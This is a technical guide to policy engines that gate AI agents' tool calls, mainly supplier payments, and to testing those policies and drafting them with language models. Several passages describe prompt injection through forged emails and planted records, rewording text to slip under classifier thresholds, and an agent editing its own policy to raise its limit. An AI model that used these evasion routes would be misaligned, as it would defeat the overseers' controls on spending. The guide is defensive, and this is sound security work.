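Keycard's *Control Tool Calls*, a guide to restricting the coding agent Claude Code, puts the label on a permit instead. A permit marked `@itl("prompt")` allows the call only after a person approves it. In the guide's example, the user first has to remove a policy that forbids deleting dashboards, since a forbid would override the new permit. This arrangement is riskier for payments because a program that ignores the label on a permit pays without asking, whereas one that ignores the label on a forbid policy refuses the payment.

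Labels on permits are better suited to notices. AWS recommends a middle tier of medium-risk actions that run without approval while an operator stays informed. After an Allow, Cedar lists the permits that applied, so the enforcement point can look for a label such as `@notify`. If it misses the label, the operator doesn't get the notice, but the policy still allows the payment.

Partial evaluation, the technique from *Beyond Denial*, could eventually replace the second query. The enforcement point would leave the approval unknown, and Cedar would return either a definite denial or the conditions an approval must meet. Cedar still marks partial evaluation as experimental.

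### Testing the eight requests

OPA's test command can run the whole table. As Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* explains, one test rule can cover many named cases, and the `with` keyword replaces the request, the stored data and even the clock:

```rego
package payments_test

import data.payments

now := time.parse_rfc3339_ns("2026-12-05T10:06:00Z")

facts := {
    "token_valid": true,
    "hash_matches": true,
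    "unapproved_today_cents": 200000,
}

signed(at) := {"signer": "maria.lopez", "signed_at": at}

cases := {
    "1": {"facts": {"amount_cents": 80000}, "expect": "allow"},
    "2": {"facts": {"amount_cents": 100000}, "expect": "allow"},
    "3": {"facts": {"amount_cents": 100001}, "expect": "ask"},
    "4": {
        "facts": {"amount_cents": 400000, "approval": signed("2026-12-05T10:02:00Z")},
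        "expect": "allow",
    },
    "5": {
        "facts": {"amount_cents": 400000, "approval": signed("2026-12-05T10:00:00Z")},
        "expect": "ask",
    },
    "6": {
        "facts": {
            "amount_cents": 400000,
            "hash_matches": false,
            "approval": signed("2026-12-05T10:02:00Z"),
        },
        "expect": "refuse",
    },
    "7": {
        "facts": {"amount_cents": 1200000, "approval": signed("2026-12-05T10:05:00Z")},
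        "expect": "refuse",
    },
    "8": {
        "facts": {"amount_cents": 90000, "unapproved_today_cents": 450000},
        "expect": "ask",
    },
}

test_decision[name] if {
    some name, c in cases
    request := {
        "principal": "purchasing-agent",
        "action": "pay_supplier",
        "resource": "supplier-114",
        "context": object.union(facts, c.facts),
    }
    payments.decision == c.expect with input as request
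        with data.approvers as ["maria.lopez"]
        with time.now_ns as now
}
```

To test the Cedar version, the company can send the same eight requests through its enforcement point, because testing the policies alone would miss mistakes in the code that combines the two answers.

### A missing field

If someone deletes the line `context has approval &&` from `approval-rule`, payments with an approval still work. Small payments within the daily limit also still work, because Cedar stops after the first half of the condition and never reads the approval.

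Request 3, for $1,000.01 without approval, exposes the mistake. The first half of the condition is false, so Cedar tries to read the missing approval, gets an error and skips the policy. No other policy forbids the payment, so Cedar returns Allow. An enforcement point that ignores errors would then make any payment up to $10,000 without approval. One that checks for errors would refuse the $1,000.01 payment instead of asking about it, so the test fails in both cases. Request 8 also exposes the mistake. Cedar's validator would find it before any test ran, since the schema marks `approval` as optional.

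The Rego listing doesn't need such a line, but Rego policies can fail in a similar way when a separate rule requires approval. In abi-core's *Policy Development*, a guide to writing rules for agents, one rule allows a finance agent to trade, another requires approval for amounts from 5,000 up to 50,000, and a third denies anything larger. If a request has no amount, the comparisons in the last two rules are undefined, so only the rule that allows the trade succeeds.

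None of the eight requests would catch this, because they all include an amount. The company needs a ninth request without one, which should be refused. The Rego listing refuses it. In the Cedar listing, both forbid policies produce errors, so the ninth request tests whether the enforcement point validates requests and handles errors.

Cerbos, another policy engine, has had the same problem. It used to treat a condition with an unknown field or a wrong type as one that didn't match, but a new strict mode turns such errors into denials (Olivier, 2026, *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*).

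### An approval that lifts the ceiling

A colleague who wants to make sure that approved payments go through might add one line to the Rego policy:

```rego
decision := "allow" if approval_ok
```

Request 4, the ordinary approved payment of $4,000, still passes its test. The new rule and the old one both return "allow", so OPA doesn't report a conflict. Request 7 fails its test because the new rule allows $12,000 without checking `payment_ok`. Request 6 also fails, because the same line lets an approval for one supplier release a payment to another.

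A similar addition in Cedar, a permit for approved payments, would change nothing, because `fixed-conditions` would still forbid the $12,000. To lift the ceiling, somebody would have to edit that policy, for example by adding an exception at the end:

```cedar
unless {
    context.token_valid &&
    context.hash_matches &&
    context.amount_cents > 0 &&
    context.amount_cents <= 1000000 ||
    context has approval
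};
```

Cedar groups conditions joined by `&&` before it applies `||`, so an approval now replaces all four conditions, including the token check. Requests 6 and 7 also reveal this error.

### What neither policy can check

Both policies rely on the enforcement point to report the facts correctly. If its code sets `token_valid` to true before checking the token and the check then crashes, neither policy can detect the error. The policies also have no currency field, so the enforcement point has to refuse payments that aren't in US dollars or convert them to US cents first.

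Neither policy reserves money or marks an approval as used, so the enforcement point has to do both.

Both listings let any approver approve payments of up to $10,000, including payments they requested themselves. A company with individual approval limits would have to add them. Cedar's documentation recommends identifiers that will never be reused, because a new employee given a former approver's name, such as `maria.lopez`, would also get that approver's authority. The listings use readable names only for illustration.

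Finally, the agent must not be able to change the policy or the list of approvers. In Keycard's guide, the user asks the coding agent to write the new rule and then reviews the edit. The software rereads the policy file on every call, so the edit takes effect immediately. If a purchasing agent could save an edit without review, it could raise its own limit and make the payment on its next call.

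## Rules that are hard to write

The payment policy fits on a page because its rules compare trustworthy fields with each other or with fixed limits. According to AI SDK, a policy engine is the right tool for a rule if its writer can point to a field in the request and write an exact check on it. The field must also be trustworthy, because a steered model can pass an exact check on a field it fills in, such as a check that `purpose` equals `pay_bill`.

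Some rules fail the test only because a fact is missing. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on federal holidays. Dogwood can't express it, because the language has no function for the day of the week and no holiday calendar. A company that runs its own enforcement point could look up the date and add a field called `bank_open`, which reduces the rule to one comparison. The rules in this table are harder to rescue:

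| Rule | What the engine lacks |
|---|---|
| Send nothing misleading to a customer | The meaning of the message |
| Pay only a payee the user named | Where the payee's name came from |
| Never change a supplier's bank details, for an agent with a shell | What the command would do |
| Get approval for risky actions, when a new tool has just appeared | What the tool does |
| Act only with permission, when a user and another agent are both involved | Whose permission counts |
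| Refund within seven days | A call to decide on |

### Rules about meaning

Suppose an agent writes to a customer, "We've sent your $120 refund", while the refund is still waiting for approval. The message has the correct recipient and contains no forbidden words, but it is misleading, and the call that sends it has no field for the message's meaning or the refund's status. AWS considers a policy engine unsuitable for a broader rule, that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest, and recommends covering such rules in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations.

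A classifier can turn part of the problem into a number. Since June 2026, AgentCore policies have been able to call Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's service for checking text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) lists prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information among the things it detects. One of AWS's policies stops a bank's agent from filing a dispute that contains a Social Security number. With shorter names, it reads:

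```text
forbid (principal, action == Action::"file_dispute", resource)
when {
    Guardrails::SensitiveInformation(
        ["SSN"], [context.input.description]
    ).maxConfidenceScore().greaterThanOrEqual(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

Guardrails examines the description and returns confidence scores, and the policy blocks the filing if the highest score is at least 0.2. AWS's translation tool used 0.2, the default for this check, because the original rule gave no threshold. The command-line tool in Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* generates a similar policy against violent content, but puts the condition in a block that begins `when guardrails`. Other companies can supply classifiers too. EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026) lists four from the security company Check Point,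 for prompt attacks, moderated content, personal data and unknown links.

The comparison with 0.2 is still exact, but the score comes from a model. If a description scores 0.19 on Monday and the provider updates the classifier overnight, the same description might score 0.21 on Tuesday. The decision would then change without any edit to the policy file, so reviewing the file no longer shows what the gateway will do. An attacker can also reword a text until its score drops below the threshold. AI SDK calls content filters of this kind best-effort and easy to bypass.

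Exact rules can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system that vets tools with logical rules, warns that a rule with a missing exception gives the same wrong answer every time. But a reviewer can find a missing exception by reading the rule, whereas finding a classifier's mistakes requires testing it on many examples and repeating the tests after each update.

A classifier is safest when it can only add restrictions. The payment limits should stay in their own forbid policies, so that a wrong score can't lift them. The company should also test what happens when the classifier doesn't respond, because in plain Cedar a forbid policy that ends in an error blocks nothing, while a permit fails safely. An AWS sample uses a permit that allows a transfer only if its text contains no account number. As printed, the sample reads a `body` argument, which the `transfer_funds` tool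 in the same guide doesn't have, so it would fail validation or never permit a transfer.

None of these classifiers checks whether a refund has gone out. For messages that matter most, the company can write the text in advance and let the agent choose only which message to send:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_template", resource)
when {
    context.template == "refund-sent" &&
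    context.refund_status == "completed"
};
```

The enforcement point reads `refund_status` from the company's records, so the agent can't announce a refund that hasn't happened. The agent could still mislead a customer by sending a true message that leaves something out. It also can't answer an unusual question from a template, so some messages have to stay free text, with a classifier or a person checking them.

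### Rules about origin

A payment to `supplier-114` looks the same whether the employee typed that name or the model copied it from a forged email. To enforce "pay only a payee the user named", the enforcement point needs a record of the value's origin, or provenance. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes tracking this for each argument, because an email's text may reasonably come from a web page but its recipient should not.

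AGENTCAP makes such a check on the arguments that a grant lists under `bound_params`, such as the recipient in the `send_money` grant. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe it as follows:

1. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and certain fields that the company controls as trusted, and free text from documents and tools as untrusted.
2. While the agent works, AGENTCAP records the values that each source made available.
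3. When the agent proposes a payment, AGENTCAP looks for the recipient among those values.
4. If only untrusted text supports the recipient, AGENTCAP refuses the payment.

A recipient that appears in both kinds of text passes, so an attacker can't block a genuine payment by mentioning its payee in a document.

AgentCore can use the session's history instead. In this rule from AWS's documentation, again with shorter names, a transfer must go to an account that an earlier lookup returned:

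```text
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Action::"get_account_balance"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
    }
};
```

AWS presents the rule as protection against accounts that the model made up. The rule doesn't show that the user chose the account, because the model decides whose account to look up. If an attacker is also a customer of the bank, an agent they have steered can look up the attacker's account and then send money to it.

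The two checks also differ when the lookup itself returns planted data, for example because an attacker has edited a supplier's record:

| Source of the account number | AGENTCAP | AgentCore rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request, with no lookup | allow | refuse |
| The model's invention | refuse | refuse |
| An attacker's email, with no lookup | refuse | refuse |
| A planted record, in a field marked untrusted | refuse | **allow** |
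| A planted record, in a field marked trusted | **allow** | **allow** |

The AgentCore rule compares two account numbers, and they match when the lookup result has been planted. AGENTCAP's decision depends on how the policy's author labeled the field. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system can't compensate for a source the policy wrongly trusts. Some of the attacks that still succeeded in their tests used an unlabeled field, and others changed an argument the policy didn't protect.

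Searching for a value's text can also mislead when every source is genuine. If an employee writes "Pay supplier-114, not supplier-115", both names are in trusted text, and a simple search would accept either. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes a system called AuthorityFlow that lists the facts needed to arrive at an argument and links each to the passage that supports it, so a name's presence in the request is not enough. But deciding whether a passage supports a fact requires interpreting the passage, which makes the check less exact than a text search.

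*Agent-Sentry* (2026) counts how many untrusted sources led to a value. If a web page names a document and the document supplies an account number, the account number has an untrusted depth of two. The paper's formula stops counting at a trusted tool, so an account number from the company's own database has a depth of zero, even if an attacker's email determined which record the agent looked up. Agent-Sentry also records where the arguments of that lookup came from, so a stricter rule could trace the value back to the email.

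Strict rules about where an agent's data comes from block some legitimate actions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a rule that allows payments only to payees that the user named or that appear in the account's transaction history. When a user told the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the rule blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in that file. The rule was also too loose in 8 of 288 attack trials, where the agent diverted the attacker's payment to a payee already in the history, which the rule permits.

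A value can also come from an accurate source and still be wrong. An agent that should write to the user's manager might instead take the legal team's address from the company directory. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested 50 attacks of this kind, and a check that looked only at each value's origin let all 50 through. Comparing the values with a description of what the user had authorized stopped all 50, though the researchers supplied the descriptions rather than having a model write them. Accepting only values written in the request also stopped the attacks, but it blocked 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because they referred to a person or web service by an alias.

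These checks protect the recipient of a message better than its content. On the paper's main set of attacks, the same system blocked all 134 that changed arguments such as recipients and file paths, but let through all 24 that changed email subjects, event descriptions or file contents. Injected text can also change which tool the model calls. If the user asks the agent to pay `supplier-114` and injected text makes the model delete that supplier instead, the supplier's name still comes from the user, so a check on the name's origin would pass. The guarantee in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* doesn't cover harmful content or the choice of tool.

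### General-purpose tools

A rule for `pay_supplier` limits payments only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent with a web-request tool might send a payment directly to the bank's server. The decision point would then receive a call to `http_request`, which the payment rules don't cover.

As with shell commands, the enforcement point can translate the request into a typed action, a structured record to which the usual rules apply. For the purchasing agent, the translation could work like this:

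| Web request | Typed action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a page on an approved supplier's site | `read_page` for supplier-114 | allow |
| Send $800 to a supplier through the bank's server | `pay_supplier` for supplier-114, 80,000 cents | apply the payment rules |
| Send data in a form the translator doesn't recognize | none | refuse |

The last row is needed because no translator covers every request. The translator also has to read the whole request. AI SDK's short example splits a shell command at its spaces and treats the first word as the program. One line of shell can contain several commands, so a rule that checks only the first few words misses the rest.

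Database queries are easier to write rules for because a parser can break them into a tree with a known role for each part. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses such a tree to refuse queries that change data or tables, add a second query's results, or contain several statements. Its system blocked all 34 attacks on queries with these checks, but let 24 through without them.

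AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a way to avoid translation. The agent writes a script in Rhai, a small language with no direct access to files or other programs. The script can act on the machine only through operations that AWS's runtime, Rex, provides, and Rex checks each one against a Cedar policy before performing it. In AWS's example, the policy permits opening and reading files, so a script that tries to create a file gets an error at that step.

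Nobody has to predict what the script will do by reading its text. But the agent has to use Rhai instead of ordinary shell commands, and a refusal can come halfway through a script, after earlier steps have taken effect. The company may then have to undo those steps.

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, whatever commands it contains. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an AWS service, still in preview, that blocks every network destination until a team allows it. Greenlight can send its policies to both AgentCore's gateway and Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Raman shows how OpenShell's network rules translate into Cedar.

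Network rules are coarse, though. A sandbox that allows connections to the bank and checks only the address can't distinguish an $800 payment from an $8,000 one. A purchasing agent that needs to make payments is better off with `pay_supplier` and no web-request tool.

### Tools discovered while running

An MCP server can add tools after the company has written its policy. Suppose a server with supplier data now also offers `get_exchange_rate` and `change_bank_details`, and the policy mentions neither. The outcome depends on the default:

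| Default | `get_exchange_rate` | `change_bank_details` |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | refused until someone writes a rule | refused until someone writes a rule |
| Ask | waits for a person | waits for a person |
| Allow | runs | **runs** |

AgentCore and Greenlight deny such calls. AI SDK's wrapper for discovered tools can deny, ask or allow by default. Its documentation recommends asking when the company trusts the server but wants a safeguard, and allowing only when the company trusts the server completely.

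A person asked to approve a call to a tool that no rule covers has little information to go on. The server's owner wrote the tool's name and description, and either could be inaccurate. Asking for approval would also worsen approval fatigue if a server added many harmless tools. For an agent that can move money, denying is the better default. The log of refused calls then shows which tools the agent needs, and someone can examine those tools and write rules for them.

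Whoever writes the rule must know which arguments determine whom or what a call affects, because the origin of those arguments must be checked. Software can guess which ones they are from their names and context, but not reliably. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports a test on 150 arguments from six outside connectors, in which the software missed 25.9% of those that needed protection.

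A discovered tool can also fall under a rule written for a different tool. If a second server offers its own `pay_supplier`, a policy that identifies tools by name alone would permit payments through that server too. AgentCore avoids this by prefixing each tool's name with the name of the connected service, as in `FundsTarget___transfer_funds`.

### Joint authority

Suppose an employee asks a planning agent to restock the office, and the planning agent tells the purchasing agent to pay a supplier. The company has to decide whose permission the payment needs. If either the employee or the planning agent may authorize it, Cedar needs two permits:

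```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when { context.user in Role::"buyers" };

permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when { context.instructed_by in Role::"buying-agents" };
```

If both must have permission, one permit contains both conditions:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when {
    context.user in Role::"buyers" &&
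    context.instructed_by in Role::"buying-agents"
};
```

| Employee may buy | Planning agent may buy | Either may | Both must |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | no | allow | refuse |
| no | yes | **allow** | refuse |
| no | no | refuse | refuse |

The third row is the confused deputy problem again. Under "either may", an intern with no right to buy anything can get a payment made by asking an agent that has the right. "Both must" is the safer default because it prevents this, as long as no other permit covers the payment.

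"Both must" has a practical problem when the employee instructs the purchasing agent directly. There is no `instructed_by` field, so the permit fails and Cedar refuses the payment. Passing a set of all the agents in between solves this:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when {
    context.user in Role::"buyers" &&
    [Agent::"planner", Agent::"stock-monitor"]
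        .containsAll(context.instructing_agents)
};
```

For a direct request, the set is empty and the employee's permission is enough. For a longer chain, every agent in the chain has to be on the list. Cedar has no loops, so it can't look up a separate spending limit for each agent in the set. The enforcement point would have to find the lowest limit and pass it to Cedar. A Rego policy could check each agent's limit with the keyword `every`.

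The user's identity should come from the access token, and the set of agents should come from signed delegations, because a manipulated model could name any agent. AGENTCAP gives messages between agents no authority. The receiving agent can use the information in a message, but its own permissions determine which calls it can make. An agent with few permissions can therefore still get one with more permissions to act, unless the policy also checks who sent the instruction.

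AgentCore can require two earlier steps to have succeeded, in either order. AWS's example joins two `formerly` conditions with `&&`, and a company could adapt it to require a budget check and a confirmation before a payment. Such a rule wouldn't establish that two parties agreed. AgentCore keeps a separate history for each user, so a second employee's confirmation under their own login wouldn't appear in the first employee's session.

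Products so far offer little help with joint authority. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems to Greenlight, according to Pogorelec, and InfoQ reports that Dogwood's roadmap includes rules for handing work between agents. Even a complete record of who instructed whom would miss some influence. If the purchasing agent reads a report that another agent wrote, the report can affect the payment even though the other agent gave no instruction. The payment then also needs a check on where its arguments came from.

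### Duties

"Refund within seven days" is a duty, so an agent can break it by doing nothing. A gate only checks the calls an agent proposes, so it can't act if the agent never proposes the refund. AgentCore's history conditions don't help either, because they reach back at most 24 hours. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's roadmap includes rules about what must eventually happen. Such a rule could detect a missed refund, but another program would still have to issue the refund.

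Some duties concern how an action happens. AWS gives the example of removing a Social Security number from a dispute before the agent saves it. A policy engine can block the save but doesn't edit the text, so a separate program has to remove the number.

The usual remedy for a deadline is to record the duty when it arises. When the company accepts a return, an ordinary program stores the refund with its due date, and a scheduled job looks for refunds due within the next two days:

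```sql
SELECT case_id
FROM refunds
WHERE completed_at IS NULL
  AND due_at < CURRENT_TIMESTAMP + INTERVAL '2' DAY;
```

The job can then make the refund itself or alert an employee. This works only if the company recognizes its duties. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) translates written rules for the Policy Machine, access control software from the US standards agency NIST. The Policy Machine doesn't check whether anyone carries out a duty, but the translation records how binding each rule is, so a company can pass the duties to an audit.

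A gate can still support a duty by refusing a later step. This Cedar policy stops the agent from closing a case before the refund has gone out:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"close_case", resource)
unless { context has refund_completed && context.refund_completed };
```

An agent that simply leaves the case open doesn't trigger the policy, so the scheduled job is still necessary.

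A gate can also cause a company to miss a deadline. If a refund is above the agent's limit and no manager responds for a week, the customer is still waiting for the money even though the approval rule worked as written. The scheduled job should therefore include refunds awaiting approval and alert someone who can approve them.

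## Writing policies from plain language and checking them

The people who know a company's rules usually write them in ordinary language. A finance manager might write "The agent may issue refunds of up to $500", and someone then has to turn that sentence into Cedar or Rego. Language models can draft the translation, but a draft can go wrong in three ways:

| Question | Example of a failure | What can answer it |
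|---|---|---|
| Is the policy well formed? | It reads a field called `ammount` | A validator with a schema |
| Is it consistent? | It requires a customer to be both gold and platinum | A solver |
| Does it match what the company meant? | It allows refunds of up to $50,000 | A person who knows the rule |

### From a sentence to a policy

AgentCore has a tool that drafts policies. According to AWS, it works as follows:

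1. An administrator describes which tools the agent may call and under what conditions.
2. A program turns the tools' MCP descriptions into a Cedar schema.
3. A language model drafts the policies in Cedar.
4. Cedar's validator checks the names and types in the draft against the schema.
5. Cedar Analysis, a set of tools based on mathematical logic, looks for faults such as a policy that allows or refuses everything.
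6. Any errors guide a corrected draft.

AgentCore returns each policy together with the part of the text it came from, as AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset* explains, so a reviewer can compare the two. The wording matters a lot. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* and its guide to drafting Dogwood policies warn about phrases like these:

| Phrase | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "when the amount is reasonable" | The limit |
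| "when A or B and C" | Whether C applies to A as well |
| "recently" | The time window |
| "after a transfer" | Whether the transfer has to succeed |
| "three transfers per hour" | Whether the limit is per caller or per account |

In August 2026, AWS extended the tool to Dogwood, so it can also draft rules about earlier calls and rules that use a text classifier. AWS recommends removing background and commentary from the document first, because the tool translates everything it is given. The tool splits the text into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, such as the ban on wire transfers at weekends. It then translates the rest, validates the results and makes a limited number of attempts to correct errors. Setting rules aside before translation prevents the model from turning them into policies that pass validation but enforce something else. Someone still has to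 review the rules it set aside, because nothing enforces them yet.

Cedar Analysis also runs when a company adds a policy by hand. By default, AgentCore rejects the policy if the analysis finds a problem. According to AWS's *CreatePolicy*, the only other setting accepts the policy whatever the analysis finds. This could be awkward for a company that deliberately combines a general permit with several prohibitions, since the analysis may flag the permit as too broad. If the company turned off rejection for that policy, AgentCore would also accept it with any other faults the analysis found.

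### How a solver checks a policy

Cedar Analysis covers every request that fits the schema, while a test tries one request at a time. In the open-source version, described in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a compiler turns each policy into a logical formula. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

In one of AWS's examples, someone has written "and" where they meant "or". With shorter names, the policy is:

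```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.tier == "Gold" && context.tier == "Platinum" }
unless { context.amount > 1000 };
```

The formula for the calls it permits is:

```text
tier = "Gold"  and  tier = "Platinum"  and  not (amount > 1000)
```

No value of `tier` can equal both words, so the solver reports that the formula can't be true. The policy therefore never permits a refund. The solver can answer other questions about policies by looking for a different kind of request:

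| Question | Request the solver looks for | Result in AWS's example |
|---|---|---|
| Can this permit ever apply? | One that the permit covers | None |
| Does this permit always apply? | One that the permit doesn't cover | None |
| Does a forbid cancel this permit? | One that the permit covers and the forbid doesn't | None |
| Does an edit allow anything new? | One that the new policies allow and the old ones refuse | 73 limited-edition items |

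The permit for bulk discounts always applies. It covers orders of at least 100 items, orders of fewer than 100 items and orders by platinum customers. The first two groups include every order, so everyone gets the discount.

The canceled permit allows refunds under $100 for gold customers. A separate policy forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Every refund that the permit covers is also forbidden, and forbid overrides permit in Cedar, so gold customers get no refunds. Each policy looks reasonable by itself, so the analysis has to consider them together. AgentCore runs this combined analysis when a company attaches a set of policies to a gateway.

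The edit concerns a permit for discounts on orders of at least 50 items. The original policy makes an exception for limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition to the exception:

```cedar
// Before
unless { context.products.contains("limited_edition") };

// After
unless {
    context.products.contains("limited_edition") &&
    context.quantity > 200
};
```

An extra condition looks stricter, but here it narrows the exception and so widens the permit:

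| Order | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 20 limited-edition items | refuse | refuse |
| 73 ordinary items | allow | allow |
| 300 limited-edition items | refuse | refuse |
| 73 limited-edition items | refuse | **allow** |

A developer who tested only the first three orders would conclude that the edit had changed nothing. The solver finds the difference even if nobody thinks to test the fourth order.

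Edits can also remove access by mistake. In another AWS example, a developer splits one policy for a photo-sharing service into three to make it easier to read. The original let owners view their own private photos, but one of the new policies forbids access to private files, even for their owners. The comparison shows that the new set allows less, and the developer fixes it by making private files an exception to the permit for public photos.

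### How far the proofs reach

A mistake in the compiler could make a faulty policy look safe. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how AWS guards against this with proofs about the compiler and the programs around it. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They show that if the analysis finds no counterexample, none exists, and that any counterexample it reports is real. They assume that the solver works correctly.

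Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight small example applications published by Cedar's developers, each with at most 15 policies. The median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and checking a whole application took at most seven seconds. The tool found possible mistakes in three applications, all of them policies that were redundant or that another policy made pointless.

The formulas model errors such as arithmetic overflow, so they would expose the fault in the limit of 8 coins a day, where the prohibition allowed a payment because the sum was too large for Cedar. If a company compared the prohibition with the permission, the analysis would report that the prohibition allows more.

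The proofs cover only requests that fit the schema. A payment whose amount arrives as text doesn't fit, so the enforcement point still has to validate every request.

### A valid policy with the wrong meaning

Suppose the model translates the finance manager's sentence about refunds of up to $500 as:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 50000 };
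```

The policy's limit of 50,000 means $500, as intended, if the refund tool counts in cents, but $50,000 if it counts in dollars. The validator accepts the policy either way because the schema describes the amount as a whole number. The solver also reports no fault, because the policy allows some refunds and not others. Someone therefore has to check which unit the tool uses.

AWS's guide to plain-language rules recommends the condition "when the email contains @example.com", which could lead to an overly broad policy. A literal translation would be `like "*@example.com*"`, which also matches `eve@example.com.attacker.net`. A company using this condition probably wants only addresses that end in `@example.com`, so the pattern shouldn't have the last asterisk.

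Another rule, from the Dogwood examples, lets the agent attempt at most three refunds per account in an hour. AWS explains that refused attempts count toward the three, but the generated policy counts `request` events, which leave out refused calls. Suppose an agent tries ten refunds of $3,000 and a separate limit refuses them all. Under the written rule, the agent has used up its attempts, but the generated policy still allows three smaller refunds.

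The choice between permit and forbid can also change a rule's meaning. AWS's tool translates "Refunds might be issued only during business hours" as a permit with a time condition. If the company has another permit for refunds without that condition, the agent can issue refunds at night. A policy that forbids refunds outside business hours would prevent this.

### How accurately models write policies

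The most detailed test of models writing Cedar comes from Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*. Their system settles what the requirements mean before a model writes the policy:

1. A model proposes a schema and a short Cedar condition for each requirement.
2. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each of these small pieces.
3. A program combines the approved pieces into requests that the policy must allow and limits on what it may allow.
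4. A model writes the policy, and Cedar's solver checks it against both.
5. If the check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy, often with an example of a request it got wrong.

They compared this with having the same model write the policy directly:

| Test | AutoCedar | Direct writing |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to a reference policy, out of 200 | 178 (89%) | 132 (66%) |
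| Requests that the schema can express, out of 316 | 270 | 253 |
| Requests that the policy also decides correctly, out of 316 | 268 (85%) | 109 (34%) |

The 316 requests came from requirements for healthcare, education and conference software. AutoCedar correctly decided nearly every request that its schema could express, so the schema is a large part of the remaining difficulty.

Vatsa and colleagues give an example of a schema that lets a rule be written, but with the wrong meaning. A musician wants band members to be able to download the tracks of a new album. A model could give each user a text field for their role and check that it contains "band member". Members of any band could then download the album. A better schema links each album to a band and each band to its members. Later checks can't detect this error because they all use the same schema. A reviewer has to notice it when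 approving the schema, and a model acting as reviewer might make the same mistake.

For Rego, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, tested a system that extracts the parts of a rule, writes the policy and generates tests for it. They started with 485 access rules from an existing dataset. The system rejected 96 of them as too ambiguous and wrote policies for the other 389, of which 371 compiled. The tests then gave these results:

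| Test | Tests written by a model | Tests written by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Policy allows what it should | 82.2% | 62.1% |
| Policy refuses what it should | 98.9% | 97.1% |

The high scores for refusals are weak evidence, because a policy that refuses every request would score 100%. The scores for allowed requests are hard to interpret. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures to faulty tests for complicated rules. If so, the policies are better than their scores. But the system derives the policy and its tests from the same reading of the rule. If it reads "managers and auditors may view reports" as requiring someone to be both, the test can contain the same error as the policy, and the policy passes. For this reason, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate writing the policy from writing the tests.

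*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a policy as correct only if it compiles and passes a style check and both kinds of test. Researchers are also using Cedar's solver to train models. *RAISE* (2026) has one model write requirements from randomly sampled specifications, and uses AutoCedar to turn them into schemas and checks. This gives exact feedback on many examples, but requirements written by a model may be clearer than those in a company's handbook.

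There is little evidence on how well these tools work for agents. The requirements that Vatsa and colleagues took from real documents concern people using ordinary software and include no rules about agents' running totals or fresh approvals. AWS writes that its feedback loop makes policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figures for Cedar or Dogwood. A company would do better to test the tool on a few dozen of its own rules, using expected decisions that someone wrote without seeing the drafts.

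### Tests, coverage and logs for Rego

OPA has no built-in counterpart to Cedar Analysis, so checking a Rego policy depends more on tests. The command `opa test` runs them without the agent or the model, and AI SDK recommends running them automatically whenever the policy changes. A separate program, Regal, checks for common mistakes and poor style.

`opa test --coverage` also reports which lines of the policy ran during the tests. This helps to find untested rules, but a line that ran may still be wrong. Coverage also doesn't reveal kinds of request that the tests leave out. For example, the eight requests for the payment policy run every line of the Rego version, but none of them omits the amount.

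Decision logs can supply some of the missing requests. An OPA server can send a record of every decision to a logging service. Before changing a policy, the company can run last month's requests through the old and new versions and look at each decision that differs. This catches changes that affect ordinary work, but misses those that affect only requests nobody made last month. In the bulk-discount example, the comparison would find the fault only if a customer had ordered between 50 and 200 limited-edition items that month.

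If the company needs the log as evidence, it also has to decide what happens when logging fails. AI SDK's shadow mode can report each decision to a function the developer supplies, but the agent continues even if that function crashes. To make a payment wait until it is logged, the developer has to put the logging inside the approval check.

### Policies that depend on history

Dogwood's temporal conditions can't be analyzed the way Cedar policies can, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. A Cedar formula describes one request with a fixed set of fields, so it can't represent a running total, which depends on a history of any number of calls. Dogwood passes the result of each temporal condition to Cedar as a field, and a solver could treat that field as simply true or false. But the solver then couldn't work out, for example, that a $5,000 cap makes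 a $10,000 cap unnecessary.

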